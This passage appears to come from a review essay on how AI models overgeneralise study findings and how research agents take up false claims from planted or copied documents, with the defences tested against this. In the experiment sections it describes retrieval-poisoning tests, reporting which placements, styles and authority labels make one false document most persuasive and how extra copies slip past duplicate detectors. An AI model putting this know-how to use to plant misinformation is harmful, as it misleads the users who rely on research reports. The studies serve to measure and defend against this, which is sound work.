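Whether wider wording does harm depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, to rate 18 research conclusions. Each conclusion had a generic version ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Participants used five-point scales to rate how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the same conclusions, 50 times each.

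On average, people and models rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points narrower than the generics and the hedged versions 0.30 points narrower, both small differences. Past-tense claims also scored very slightly higher for credibility, which suggests that writing "improved" instead of "improves" does not make a claim less convincing.

The differences between groups were often larger. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points narrower and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points broader. ChatGPT-5 also gave credibility ratings more than one point higher than laypeople did.

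Putting the conclusions in the past tense widened these gaps. Adding up the published estimates shows that psychologists rated past-tense claims about 0.8 points narrower than laypeople did, while DeepSeek rated them about 0.8 points broader than laypeople did. When a psychologist writes that a treatment "helped", meaning that it helped the people in the study, a lay reader may well take this as a claim about people in general. Peters and colleagues conclude that the past tense may protect lay readers less than its supporters assume, which weakens the case for a hidden instruction to use it. This finding also gives Grawitch some support, because if laypeople read "was" and "is" much the same way, a change of tense alone misleads them less than the coding rules imply.

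The participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% the bare generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". One explained that "it is 1 research finding of 1 study done in 1 specific way". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time. Like most of the people, DeepSeek usually chose "suggests" (56% of the time), although it had rated generics as broader than ChatGPT-5 did. A model's ratings therefore may not predict what it will write.

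DeepSeek often justified its ratings by pointing to related findings or to a consensus, and there is a great deal of such research on statins. Peters and colleagues accept that high ratings can be warranted, but they warn that a model drawing on published work also inherits that work's bias against null results. Participants saw each conclusion as a single sentence, without the surrounding article. Fifty answers from one model are also not comparable to answers from 50 people, since the model's answers all come from the same program.

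### The human habit of generalising

People also overgeneralise, and models may have learned to do so from them. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022), in *Generalization Bias in Science*, argue that this tendency operates automatically and that scientists often generalise without meaning to. Their account is theoretical and based on other people's experiments.

Part of the argument is mathematical. Suppose someone wants to state exactly which members of a group of 100 people a claim applies to. Each person is either covered or not, so there are 2^100 possibilities, more than 10^30. Considering only a few characteristics reduces the number, but it grows quickly as characteristics are added. Three yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 8 subgroups and give 2^8 = 256 possible scopes for the claim. Five give 32 subgroups and over four billion scopes. Nobody can check them all, so people have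 to ignore most of the qualifiers that might matter.

This helps explain why scientists overgeneralise, but it's less of an excuse for someone summarising a study. The abstract already includes the participants, doses and study period, so the summariser only has to keep them.

The 2022 paper describes an experiment by Sutherland and colleagues that is closer to that task. Participants had to memorise statements about invented animals, some about "many" of the animals and some generic. They remembered 63.5% of the "many" statements as generics and made the opposite mistake significantly less often. Distracting them with a second task did not significantly change the error rate, which is a reason to think the tendency is automatic.

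Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman found that people infer a higher prevalence from a generic statement than they require to accept it. Participants who were told that, say, 30% of an invented species called lorches had some feature tended to accept that "lorches have" the feature. Other participants, who were told that the generic was true, estimated that over 90% of lorches had the feature. A finding that holds for a minority can thus become a generic that people accept, and the next reader may apply it to almost everyone. Both experiments used Western participants and imaginary animals, so they are suggestive at most about how doctors read medical abstracts.

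### Possible causes in training

Models learn to write from human text, and scientific text is full of generics. A model that replaces "improved" with "improves" may therefore be following the usual style of the papers it learned from. The 88 generalised abstracts from the general journals show that this style is common. But this explanation is incomplete, because Claude 2 generalised 19 medical summaries and LLaMA 3.3 generalised 89, even though they were trained on broadly similar text.

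Preference training could account for some of that difference. After a model has learned from text, people compare or rate its answers, and it is trained further to give the kind they prefer. If raters like answers that sound confident and widely useful, the model may learn to leave out qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies in which this training made models express unwarranted confidence or hedge less. Those studies concern how confident a model sounds rather than how broadly it generalises, and a summary can be confident and still narrow ("the drug worked in these 120 adults").

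As support, Peters and Chin-Yee mention ChatGPT-4.5, which generalised less than most of the other new models and was only available as a preview when they tested it. They reason that a model still in development should show less of the effect. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one model and a preview may already have had a lot of preference training. They also raise the possibility of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an earlier skill while learning a new one, and the lost skill here would be keeping to the source.

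In the 2026 study, Peters and colleagues raise the possibility that models write generics so often because they have learned to associate them with broad and credible findings. The ratings fit that idea, but the researchers describe their results as correlational, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek preferred different wording.

None of these experiments tested a cause directly. Researchers could test the effect of preference training directly by giving one model the same abstracts before and after that stage and counting the generalised conclusions each time. To test the influence of scientific writing, they could train two otherwise identical models, one on papers with generics and one on papers without. Comparing finished products from different companies can't separate the explanations, because the products differ in their training text, training methods and hidden instructions.

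## Experiments that add one false document to a research task

A model summarising a single study has only that study to work from, but a deep research agent can search for other sources and notice when only one document supports a claim. To test whether agents do this, researchers plant a document with an invented conclusion among the agent's sources. No other source contains that conclusion, so if the agent reports it, researchers know it relied on the planted document. They couldn't trace a true claim about statins this way, because it could have come from one article, from twenty or from the model's training.

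### A false conclusion for each of 100 tasks

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, built a system called MisKnow-Agent to run this test on a large scale. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, an existing test set for deep research agents. For each task, a language model wrote one specific false conclusion with numbers in it, then documents supporting it. Each document supposedly came from an institution of high, medium or low authority and was written as an academic paper, blog article, news story or social media post. With five institutions at each level and four styles, there were 60 documents per task and 6,000 in all, of which 5,933 passed the checks.

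Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five language models with web search all classed it as misleading. They also checked each of the 100 conclusions against official records and published research, and confirmed that all were false.

Zhu and colleagues then added documents to the search results of two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker. A framework is the program around a model that plans the searches, stores the results and assembles the report. They ran each framework with three models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, for a total of six configurations. The other search results came from the real web, and the researchers published nothing false online. They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, a closed commercial system.

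The score is the percentage of reports that adopted the false conclusion. A report counted only if it presented the conclusion as its own. Reports that quoted the conclusion, attributed it to a source, rejected it or called the evidence uncertain did not count. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored the reports. Two people also scored 300 of them without seeing the model's labels, which matched their agreed labels 99.7% of the time.

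An agent can adopt a conclusion without calling it a consensus. For example, it can write that a method improves accuracy by 17% without mentioning what experts think. In at least one task, however, the invented conclusion concerned a feature of a chemistry program and included the claim that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it. An agent that repeated this figure would be claiming a consensus based on one document. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

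### One document or several

Without an added document, none of the six configurations adopted a false conclusion. With one added document, they adopted it in 54.7% of reports on average. The average was 59.5% with two documents, 61.0% with three, 60.3% with four and 58.3% with five.

No agent adopted the fictitious finding without a planted document. This is unsurprising, because none would arrive at the same finding by chance, but it does mean that the planted documents caused the adoptions. The lack of any large rise after the first document is more informative. An agent that required a second source would adopt almost nothing with one document and far more with two. These agents mostly didn't wait for a second source, even though, as calculated earlier, a surprising claim is still probably false after one moderately reliable report.

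Gemini Deep Research came closer to requiring more than one source. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, then stayed between 50% and 56% with four or five. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local files and left online search on. An agent might reasonably treat a user's own file differently from a web page, so the 27% isn't directly comparable with the 54.7%. The rise suggests that the agent treated extra documents as corroboration, even though they all repeated one invented conclusion.

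An agent has to retrieve a false document before it can adopt the document's conclusion. With up to three paper-style documents from high-authority sources, the usual setting in these tests, adoption ranged from 50% to 76% across the six configurations, and from 51% to 81% among runs that retrieved at least one false document. With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 55% of runs and DeerFlow in 76%. Most of that gap arose because WebThinker retrieved none of the false documents in 28% of its runs. When it did retrieve one, it adopted the conclusion 76% of the time, compared with 81% for DeerFlow. Failing to retrieve false documents is poor protection, since an agent can miss true documents in the same way. For the other two models, the difference between the frameworks was not statistically significant.

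### When the true evidence is within reach

Zhu and colleagues used invented claims, so little on the web contradicted them directly. Someone who looks up a new software feature that doesn't exist will usually find nothing about it, and a careful person might also believe a paper that seems to come from a leading university. MisKnow-Agent's tests included no human readers for comparison.

*DRNOISE* (2026) uses 100 tasks, each with an answer that an agent can work out from business records by two separate routes. The researchers add a short document that states a wrong answer and leave the records in place. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The certificate dates and delivery records point to one firm, but the added document, a trade-magazine review, names another.

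Four of the five models did well without the false document, but adding it lowered their accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1%. In one set of GPT-5.4 runs, the agent retrieved both the false document and at least one true record in all 100 tasks. But it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches, compared with 7.1 without the false document, and found a complete set of records leading to the answer in 16 tasks, compared with 45. When the researchers gave the model all the records directly, it answered 100 tasks correctly without the false document and 91 with it. So GPT-5.4 could reason from the records, but when it had to search for them, it usually accepted the false document's answer.

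The test is harsh in a different way from MisKnow-Agent, because only the false document states its answer outright. Replacing one set of records with a report that stated the right answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 63%. For many real questions, somebody has already written down the right answer, so I expect a smaller loss of accuracy on those than the headline figures show.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) found a similar drop in accuracy using an invented web of 15,476 articles, where several independent articles supported each true claim. Placing one false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model barely searched more, making 6.6 tool calls per question instead of 6.5. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The human sample was small, and Shah and Ozgur meant it only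 to show that the questions were answerable.

Researchers in one study suspect that models rely too heavily on whatever ranks first, but they tested only the top position. The MisKnow-Agent findings count against this explanation, at least within a single page of results. Adoption averaged 66.2% with the false documents at the top of the list and 64.5% with them at the bottom.

Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot and Gemini were describing the made-up illness "bixonimania" as real in April 2024, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. These were 2024 versions of the chatbots, and nobody ran a controlled comparison.

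### A document that arrives just before the report

Zhu and colleagues also varied when the false documents arrived. They put them in the first set of search results, made them available to later searches, or placed up to three at the end of the last set of results, just before the agent wrote its report. Average adoption was 40.5% at the start, 44.2% during the research and 85.5% at the end, where every configuration scored between 77% and 94%.

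A false claim that the agent reads early can be lost before the report is written, because the agent keeps reading, condenses its findings and may find something that displaces the claim. WebThinker condenses more than DeerFlow. It splits the task into smaller queries, compresses the results into a memory and drafts the report section by section. WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 27.7% of reports when the documents came at the start and in 87.7% when they came at the end. For DeerFlow, the figures were 53.3% and 83.3%.

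WebThinker probably lost or diluted the early documents along the way and did little to check those that survived. If it had been checking claims before writing them up, it should have kept some of its advantage at the end. In the WebThinker runs with DeepSeek-V4 Pro that Zhu and colleagues inspected, the agent stored false evidence early and reused it when writing the report. By then the claim is one note among many, and unless some step makes the agent look for other sources that report it, the agent can write it up like any other finding.

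The effect could also arise because models give extra weight to whatever they read last. Another possible explanation is that the late documents were certain to appear in the results, whereas those in the middle condition appeared only if a later search matched them. Having the agent reread its earlier results after the late document arrived would show how much of the effect is due to recency. Whichever explanation is right, it is risky to rely on one source found in a last search to fill a gap in the draft.

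### The name on the document and the way it reads

Adoption averaged 61.0% for documents from high-authority institutions, 57.7% for medium and 46.2% for low. Style made a bigger difference, with adoption in 61.0% of reports for paper-like documents, 53.0% for blog articles, 44.0% for news stories and 37.5% for social media posts, although all the documents supported the same conclusion.

Some of the effect of style may come from length and detail rather than deference to academic form. The papers were the longest documents, followed by the blog articles, the news stories and the posts, and adoption followed the same order. The comparison of authority levels is easier to interpret because Zhu and colleagues asked for the same quality of writing at every level. Gemini Deep Research's adoption rate fell from 54% for high authority to 46% for medium, then dropped sharply to 8% for low.

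Some deference to authority is sensible, but a source's name is easy to fake. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, each fact with an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users, as many people would with nothing else to go on. A false claim may not need a very impressive source, however. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong answer on 54% of the tasks it had previously solved when the false document was an anonymous forum post, 84% when it was a trade review and 83% when it was an official audit report.

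Professional wording may also help a false claim pass as true. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study of 20 models by Omar and colleagues, who found that existing safety filters could not reliably distinguish true health claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language.

### Statistics that cannot be right

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested which parts of a message give it influence. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and asked each model for its own estimate. They changed only how one source's claim was presented. The claim was either a bare figure or a figure accompanied by a suitable method, technical jargon from an unsuitable method, or valid or impossible statistics.

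In the customer example, the impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. For a share near 75%, the usual formula gives a width of

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. An interval as narrow as the one in the chat would need about eight million customers.

Pradhan and Goley measured the source's influence as

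(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (this source's figure − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed this one. When no other source agreed with it, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Across all six models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. The unsuitable jargon added almost none, so the models responded to how a source described its method, but much less to whether its numbers were possible.

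All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they saw the message alone, with instructions to review its statistics. They also criticised every valid claim, so this figure counts only reviews that named the actual flaw. No model caught a subtler error, a p-value lower than the study's design allowed, more than 23% of the time.

In the four-source chat, the five models whose reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of cases and often endorsed the source anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one interval suspicious, then decided to give the source "significant weight".

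Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two of the models. The classifiers could tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the model read a single source, but did little better than chance when it read four. So in the chat, the models may never have encoded that the numbers were impossible, though they could also have encoded it in a form the classifiers couldn't detect.

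MisKnow-Agent shows a similar gap. The three models that ran its agents were among the five that had classed every retained document as misleading. They did so when they were shown each document alone and told to find out whether its central claim was real, but they often adopted the claim when they had a research question to answer instead. An important difference between the experiments is that Pradhan and Goley's models read a fixed chat and could not search for more information.

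### Asking for corroboration, and reviewing the report afterwards

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. In the first, they added an instruction after the user's question to treat retrieved information as unverified, base important claims on a primary source or on independent reliable sources, and qualify or omit the rest. In the second, the same model reviewed the finished report. It searched again for each important claim, then kept, corrected, qualified or removed it.

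| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion (range across three models) |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to corroborate | 37–57% |
| Claim-by-claim review | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the instruction and the review worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62% with both, slightly worse than with the instruction alone (57%) or the review alone (58%). With 100 tasks, differences that small could be chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the reviewer, searching the same pool, found the false documents again and accepted them. This obstacle is realistic because a misleading web page is still there when an agent checks its work.

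Instructions had mixed results in the other experiments too. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. Two more specific instructions, which told the agent to distinguish summaries from underlying records, raised accuracy to 64% and 67%, but the researchers wrote those knowing what the trap was. Pradhan and Goley found that asking models to think critically made no meaningful difference. Asking them to check whether the statistics were consistent reduced the influence of valid statistics as well as impossible ones.

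They conclude that no prompt made the models selective. Their figures are slightly more encouraging for Claude Opus 4.5, where asking it to check statistics lowered the influence score by 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reductions were 0.15 and 0.17, which looks like general distrust.

Zhu and colleagues measured only how often the defences stopped false conclusions, so their results don't show how many true ones the agents also dropped. An agent that left out every claim with a single source would score a perfect 0%, but its users wouldn't learn about a sound new trial that nobody had yet repeated. Under the scoring rule, an agent can mention such a claim without being counted as adopting it, for example by writing "one paper claims a 17% improvement, and no other source confirms it".

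## Experiments that show models copies of the same report

The planted documents in those tests were different texts that shared one invented conclusion. On the web, a research assistant may also find the same text many times, because news sites reprint each other's stories. Several research teams have therefore varied the number of copies a model sees, and some have told the model which reports share a source.

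People also have trouble with copied information. In correlation neglect, they treat pieces of information that share an origin as independent (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019). In the illusion of consensus, they fail to tell true consensus from false, for instance when several articles all rest on one original source (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019). Shao and colleagues cite both papers as background to a common remedy, telling a model to count each source once.

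Repeating a statement can persuade people of it even when nobody pretends it has several sources. Schuster and colleagues cite psychological experiments on the "illusory truth effect", in which participants rated a statement as more accurate after a single repetition, whether or not it was true. In a 1992 study, repetition outweighed the source's credibility.

### How much of the news is copied

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measures how common copies are in a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from an archive of news from 2017 to 2019. Metales and colleagues compared five-word sequences from the start of each article and linked two articles from different outlets if the Jaccard overlap was at least 0.6. This linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Most groups of linked articles, which they call chains, included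 only two outlets, but 165 of the 12,243 chains included more than ten.

The researchers also sorted 150 linked pairs by cause. Wire stories from news agencies accounted for 52 pairs, newspapers with the same owner for 40, syndicated pieces for 22, press releases for 8 and an aggregator for 1. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. An AI assistant drafted these labels, and two of the researchers checked a subset without seeing the drafts. Removing the shared text before matching eliminated most of the false matches and left the overall figure at 18.9%.

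The true share is probably higher. The sample held about 28% of the archive, so it lacked the matching articles for many copies, and the method can't recognise thoroughly reworded articles. The figure covers only news, and copying between scholarly papers may be more or less common.

### From one report to three

Metales and colleagues then asked four language models to act as fact-checkers. Many of the claims were about invented people, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. One such claim was that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The prompt listed one or more news reports, each consisting of an outlet's name and one sentence stating the claim, and the model answered true or false. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 false claims.

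| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
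| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten identical reports, with the same note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |
| Three identical reports, with a table of their original source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of these claims. Llama 3.2 and phi4, two fairly small models that Metales and colleagues ran themselves, accepted far more after three identical reports than after one. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims after one report, so copies could raise that figure only slightly. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested also adopted a false conclusion about as often with five documents as with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance.

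The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false claims, because the reports were their only source of information.

It's also debatable whether the models were wrong to accept more claims after three identical reports. "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima" is so short that three reporters who had each checked a birth register might well write the same sentence. The outlets had different names, and nothing in the prompt indicated a common origin. A careful reader could give three such reports somewhat more weight than one, though the jump from 6% to 71% is harder to defend.

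Forcing the models to choose between true and false did not cause the effect, which also appeared when phi4 could answer "unsure". It gave that answer for 68% of the claims after one report but for 4% after three identical ones, as the copies led it to accept claims it had doubted.

Llama 3.2 and phi4 both accepted fewer claims after reading ten copies of a report than after reading three, and Metales and colleagues found no full explanation. Phi4 accepted claims as often when three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports as when it read three copies alone, so prompt length did not cause its drop. Some of its answers to the ten-copy prompts hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, but excluding them raises its acceptance rate only from 50% to 61%.

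### Telling the model that reports share a source

The tests are easier to judge when they reveal where the reports came from. In one version, a note stated that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as a single source. An exact copy adds no evidence, so a model that used this note correctly would accept a claim as often after three reprints as after one report.

Llama 3.2 accepted 74% of the claims despite the note and phi4 accepted 82%, rates not significantly different from those without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake by accepting none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% after a single report. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people. Three reprints of a story can't be weaker evidence than one copy of it, so the model apparently treated the note as a warning about the story itself.

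Part of this overreaction comes from the true-or-false format. When "unsure" was an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of the claims after one report and for all of them after reprints with the note. This gap is much smaller than in the true-or-false format, and "unsure" is a sensible answer when the only evidence about a stranger is one unverified report. A research assistant can always say that it found only one source, so the three-option results are probably the better guide to how a note would work in practice.

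Gemini 2.5 Flash responded less consistently. With the note, it accepted 79% of claims after three reprints and 20% after ten, although ten reprints of one story are no stronger evidence than three. Gemini and Llama 3.2 responded more to a table that listed the original wire story beside each outlet's name, with no instruction about what to conclude.

Incorrect notes also affected acceptance, but only by lowering it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim after three differently worded reports, but only 36% when a note incorrectly described the reports as rewrites of one story. No model accepted significantly more claims when a note falsely described three identical reports as independent. The second result protects against people who lie about their sources being independent, but an assistant that wrongly labels two separate investigations as copies could lead the model to reject a true finding.

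*Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a milder form of this problem. According to Shao and colleagues, statements about sources reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale. A report that is right 65% of the time adds about 0.62 on that scale, so the reduction was at most about a fifth of what one such report adds.

A model may also recognise that reports share an origin but fail to use that fact. Shao and colleagues draw this conclusion from *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) and from work by Krishna and colleagues on medical claims, where models gave too much weight to evidence from the same trial. Similarly, Pradhan and Goley's models could identify impossible statistics in isolation but often relied on them in a conversation.

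### Repetition against a more credible source

Schuster and colleagues tested the effect of repetition when two sources disagree, whereas no report in the fact-checking test contradicted the others. They used the same 13 models and fictional facts as in their comparison of source types. One table of facts came from a government agency and a conflicting one from a social media user. The models had to choose one of the two answers, and the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each answer.

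When the prompt repeated the conflicting table under the names of two different social media users, all 13 models favoured it over the government agency's version, and their preference shifted by an average of 33.9 percentage points. Repeating the table under the same user's name shifted it by almost as much, 30.0 points. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still preferred the government agency's version.

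A second user's support might deserve some weight if the two users had found the fact separately, but one user posting the same thing twice deserves no extra weight. Yet repeating the text influenced the models a great deal, while adding a second supporter without repeating the text influenced them little.

These results seem to conflict with those of Metales and colleagues, who found that three copies from one outlet did not raise acceptance in Llama 3.2. Both teams used the version with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), but they gave it different tasks. In the study by Metales and colleagues, the model could reject a single claim however often it appeared, while Schuster and colleagues made it choose between two versions based only on source and repetition.

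Schuster and colleagues also instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources. The instruction included the sentence "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." It weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases the models did not return to their original order of preference.

Schuster and colleagues got better results by training Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points in conflicts between government agencies and social media users. The training examples had contained only newspapers and private individuals, so the model had learned something more general than a rule about particular sources. The result is limited to this one model, reading tidy tables and picking between two answers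 without writing out any reasoning.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

Putting both users' names above one table is a simple way to remove a copy. Metales and colleagues tested this kind of remedy on a larger scale. A detector groups reports into chains, and the model sees only the earliest report from each chain, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model to follow a note.

One experiment simulated a stream of news arriving over 30 days. A model judged each claim on the reports received so far, and a second model was then trained on the claims the first had accepted. Each false claim had one original report and ten copies. Half of the false claims were about invented people and half contradicted well-known facts. True claims came from one, two or three independent chains of reports.

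Phi4 accepted 33% of the copied false claims when given one report per chain, compared with 57% when given every report. The rate fell from 56% to 35% for Llama 3.2, from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash improved least because it usually accepted a claim after a single report. Acceptance of true claims fell by only 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

The remedy let so many false claims through partly because the detector missed some copies. It recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints, which sounds good until there are ten of them. If each miss is a matter of separate chance, the probability of missing at least one is

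1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.57

and the missed copy then looks like a second independent source. Someone spreading a false story can improve the odds by publishing more copies.

Simple counting rules did worse than the models. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports accepted every copied falsehood and only a quarter of the true claims. A rule that required two chains still accepted 57% of the copied falsehoods, and it rejected every true claim that came from a single source.

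### Copies in different words

A detector that compares wording doesn't work on thoroughly reworded text. Metales and colleagues had three language models each rewrite 200 news articles, and the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to the originals.

They therefore added a second test, based on names and numbers. A rewrite usually keeps the people, places, dates and figures of the original, while an independent reporter tends to add new ones. The test calculates what share of these items in the later report is missing from the earlier one, and treats the later report as a copy if that share is below 40%. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports of the same event.

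Metales and colleagues then inserted the claims into real news articles and ran both detectors on the articles. The table shows the share of claims accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, with reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, with reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details added | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
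| False, from two sources that coordinated | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The drop for reprints is partly circular, because the same detector had found the chains that the reprints came from. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem. They are also better than the simulation predicted, because the detector's misses were concentrated in a few articles. When phi4 rewrote 20 articles ten times each, the detector missed 6% of the rewrites, but only 15% of the articles had at least one undetected rewrite. If the misses had been spread at random, 46% would have had one.

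Phi4 accepted only slightly fewer true claims after copies were removed. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 percentage points, a loss of nearly a third of those it had been accepting, because repetition had led it to accept those claims too. Removing copies corrects the evidence, but a model that accepts a claim only after several reports will then reject more true claims.

The test based on names has a weakness that matters more for research assistants. It recognised only 17% of 63 pairs of real articles in which journalists had worked from the same source. A journalist who writes up the press release about the sleep supplement might phone another sleep researcher for a comment, and the new name and quotation make the article look independent even though it adds nothing about whether the supplement works. Comparing wording was much better at distinguishing these human-written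 articles from independent reports, because some of them keep long passages of the source. Neither test can detect when two sources agree on a false story without copying each other.

Metales and colleagues suggest adding the clues that journalists use, such as agency credits, outlet ownership and publication time, but have not yet tested them. In all their runs, the model read only the outlet's name and one sentence, while a research assistant reads whole documents that may mention where the information came from.

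### Counting sources once when their reports are not copies

Reports can also be partly dependent on each other, like the trials described earlier that used the same flawed questionnaire. Shao and colleagues tested whether models can weigh such reports correctly, and how prompting them to count each source once affects the results.

Each of their 2,976 puzzles had a hidden answer, 0 or 1, and two sources that each gave three reports. Each report was right 65% of the time. The model had to give the probability that the hidden answer was 1. The prompt included the reports' accuracy, the starting probability, which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated, so this probability always had an exact correct value.

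If all six reports agree and the starting probability is 50%, the correct probability falls from 97.6% to 77.5% as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. The table also shows how the instruction to count each source once changed the models' error, measured as the average squared difference from the correct probability. A plus sign means the instruction made the answers worse.

| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Correct answer if all six agree | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
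|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 97.6% | +0.0440 | +0.0295 | −0.0140 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89.2% | +0.0228 | +0.0066 | −0.0022 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 82.9% | +0.0123 | −0.0095 | −0.0047 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 77.5% | 0 | −0.0302 | −0.0030 |

Without the instruction to use only the earliest report from each source, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct probability in all but three of the 5,952 cases, so the instruction could hardly improve their answers. Both models followed it exactly, and when the errors were independent they discarded four good reports out of six. If all six agreed, the models would answer 77.5% instead of 97.6%. Squared error rose by an average of 0.044 for both models, which is what a typical miss of about 21 percentage points would produce.

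Claude Haiku 5.5 also followed the instruction closely, but without it, the model had been making the mistake the instruction is meant to prevent. When told that three reports were exact copies, it gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports. The instruction to count them once removed nearly all of this error. When the reports' errors were independent, the same instruction made Haiku's answers worse, because its own answers had been better than those the rule produced.

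GPT-6 Luna's answers came closer to the correct ones with the instruction, even though it did not follow the rule. Without the instruction, it repeated the starting probability in about half of its answers, as if there were no reports. It did this less often with the instruction. Its answers then matched the rule's in about 23% of the puzzles, but in nearly all of those the rule's answer was the starting probability. When the rule gave any other answer, Luna almost never matched it. The improvement was clear only when the errors were independent, and at the other three levels it could be due to chance.

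Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly but got worse, so testing whether a model follows an instruction can't show whether the instruction helps.

Part of the error came from choosing the earliest report. When a source's three reports split two to one, the earliest is the odd one out a third of the time, and the model then counts the source on the wrong side. Using the majority of each source's reports instead would reduce the rule's error with independent reports from 0.045 to 0.019. Shao and colleagues calculated this figure but did not test the majority rule on the models.

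A formula outside the model can also discount repeated reports too much. *Consensus Is Not Evidence*, an anonymous conference submission, discounts documents according to how much they overlap. When Shao and colleagues adapted this discount to their puzzles, three agreeing reports from one source counted as 0.6 of a report, though even exact copies should count as one. They used their own adaptation with one fixed setting, so the result doesn't show how well the original method works on its intended task.

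They also tried a gentler note telling the model that copies add nothing and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note never raised the error of any of the four commercial models by more than 0.0002. But with exact copies, it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the instruction to count once.

### Reasoning and other differences between models

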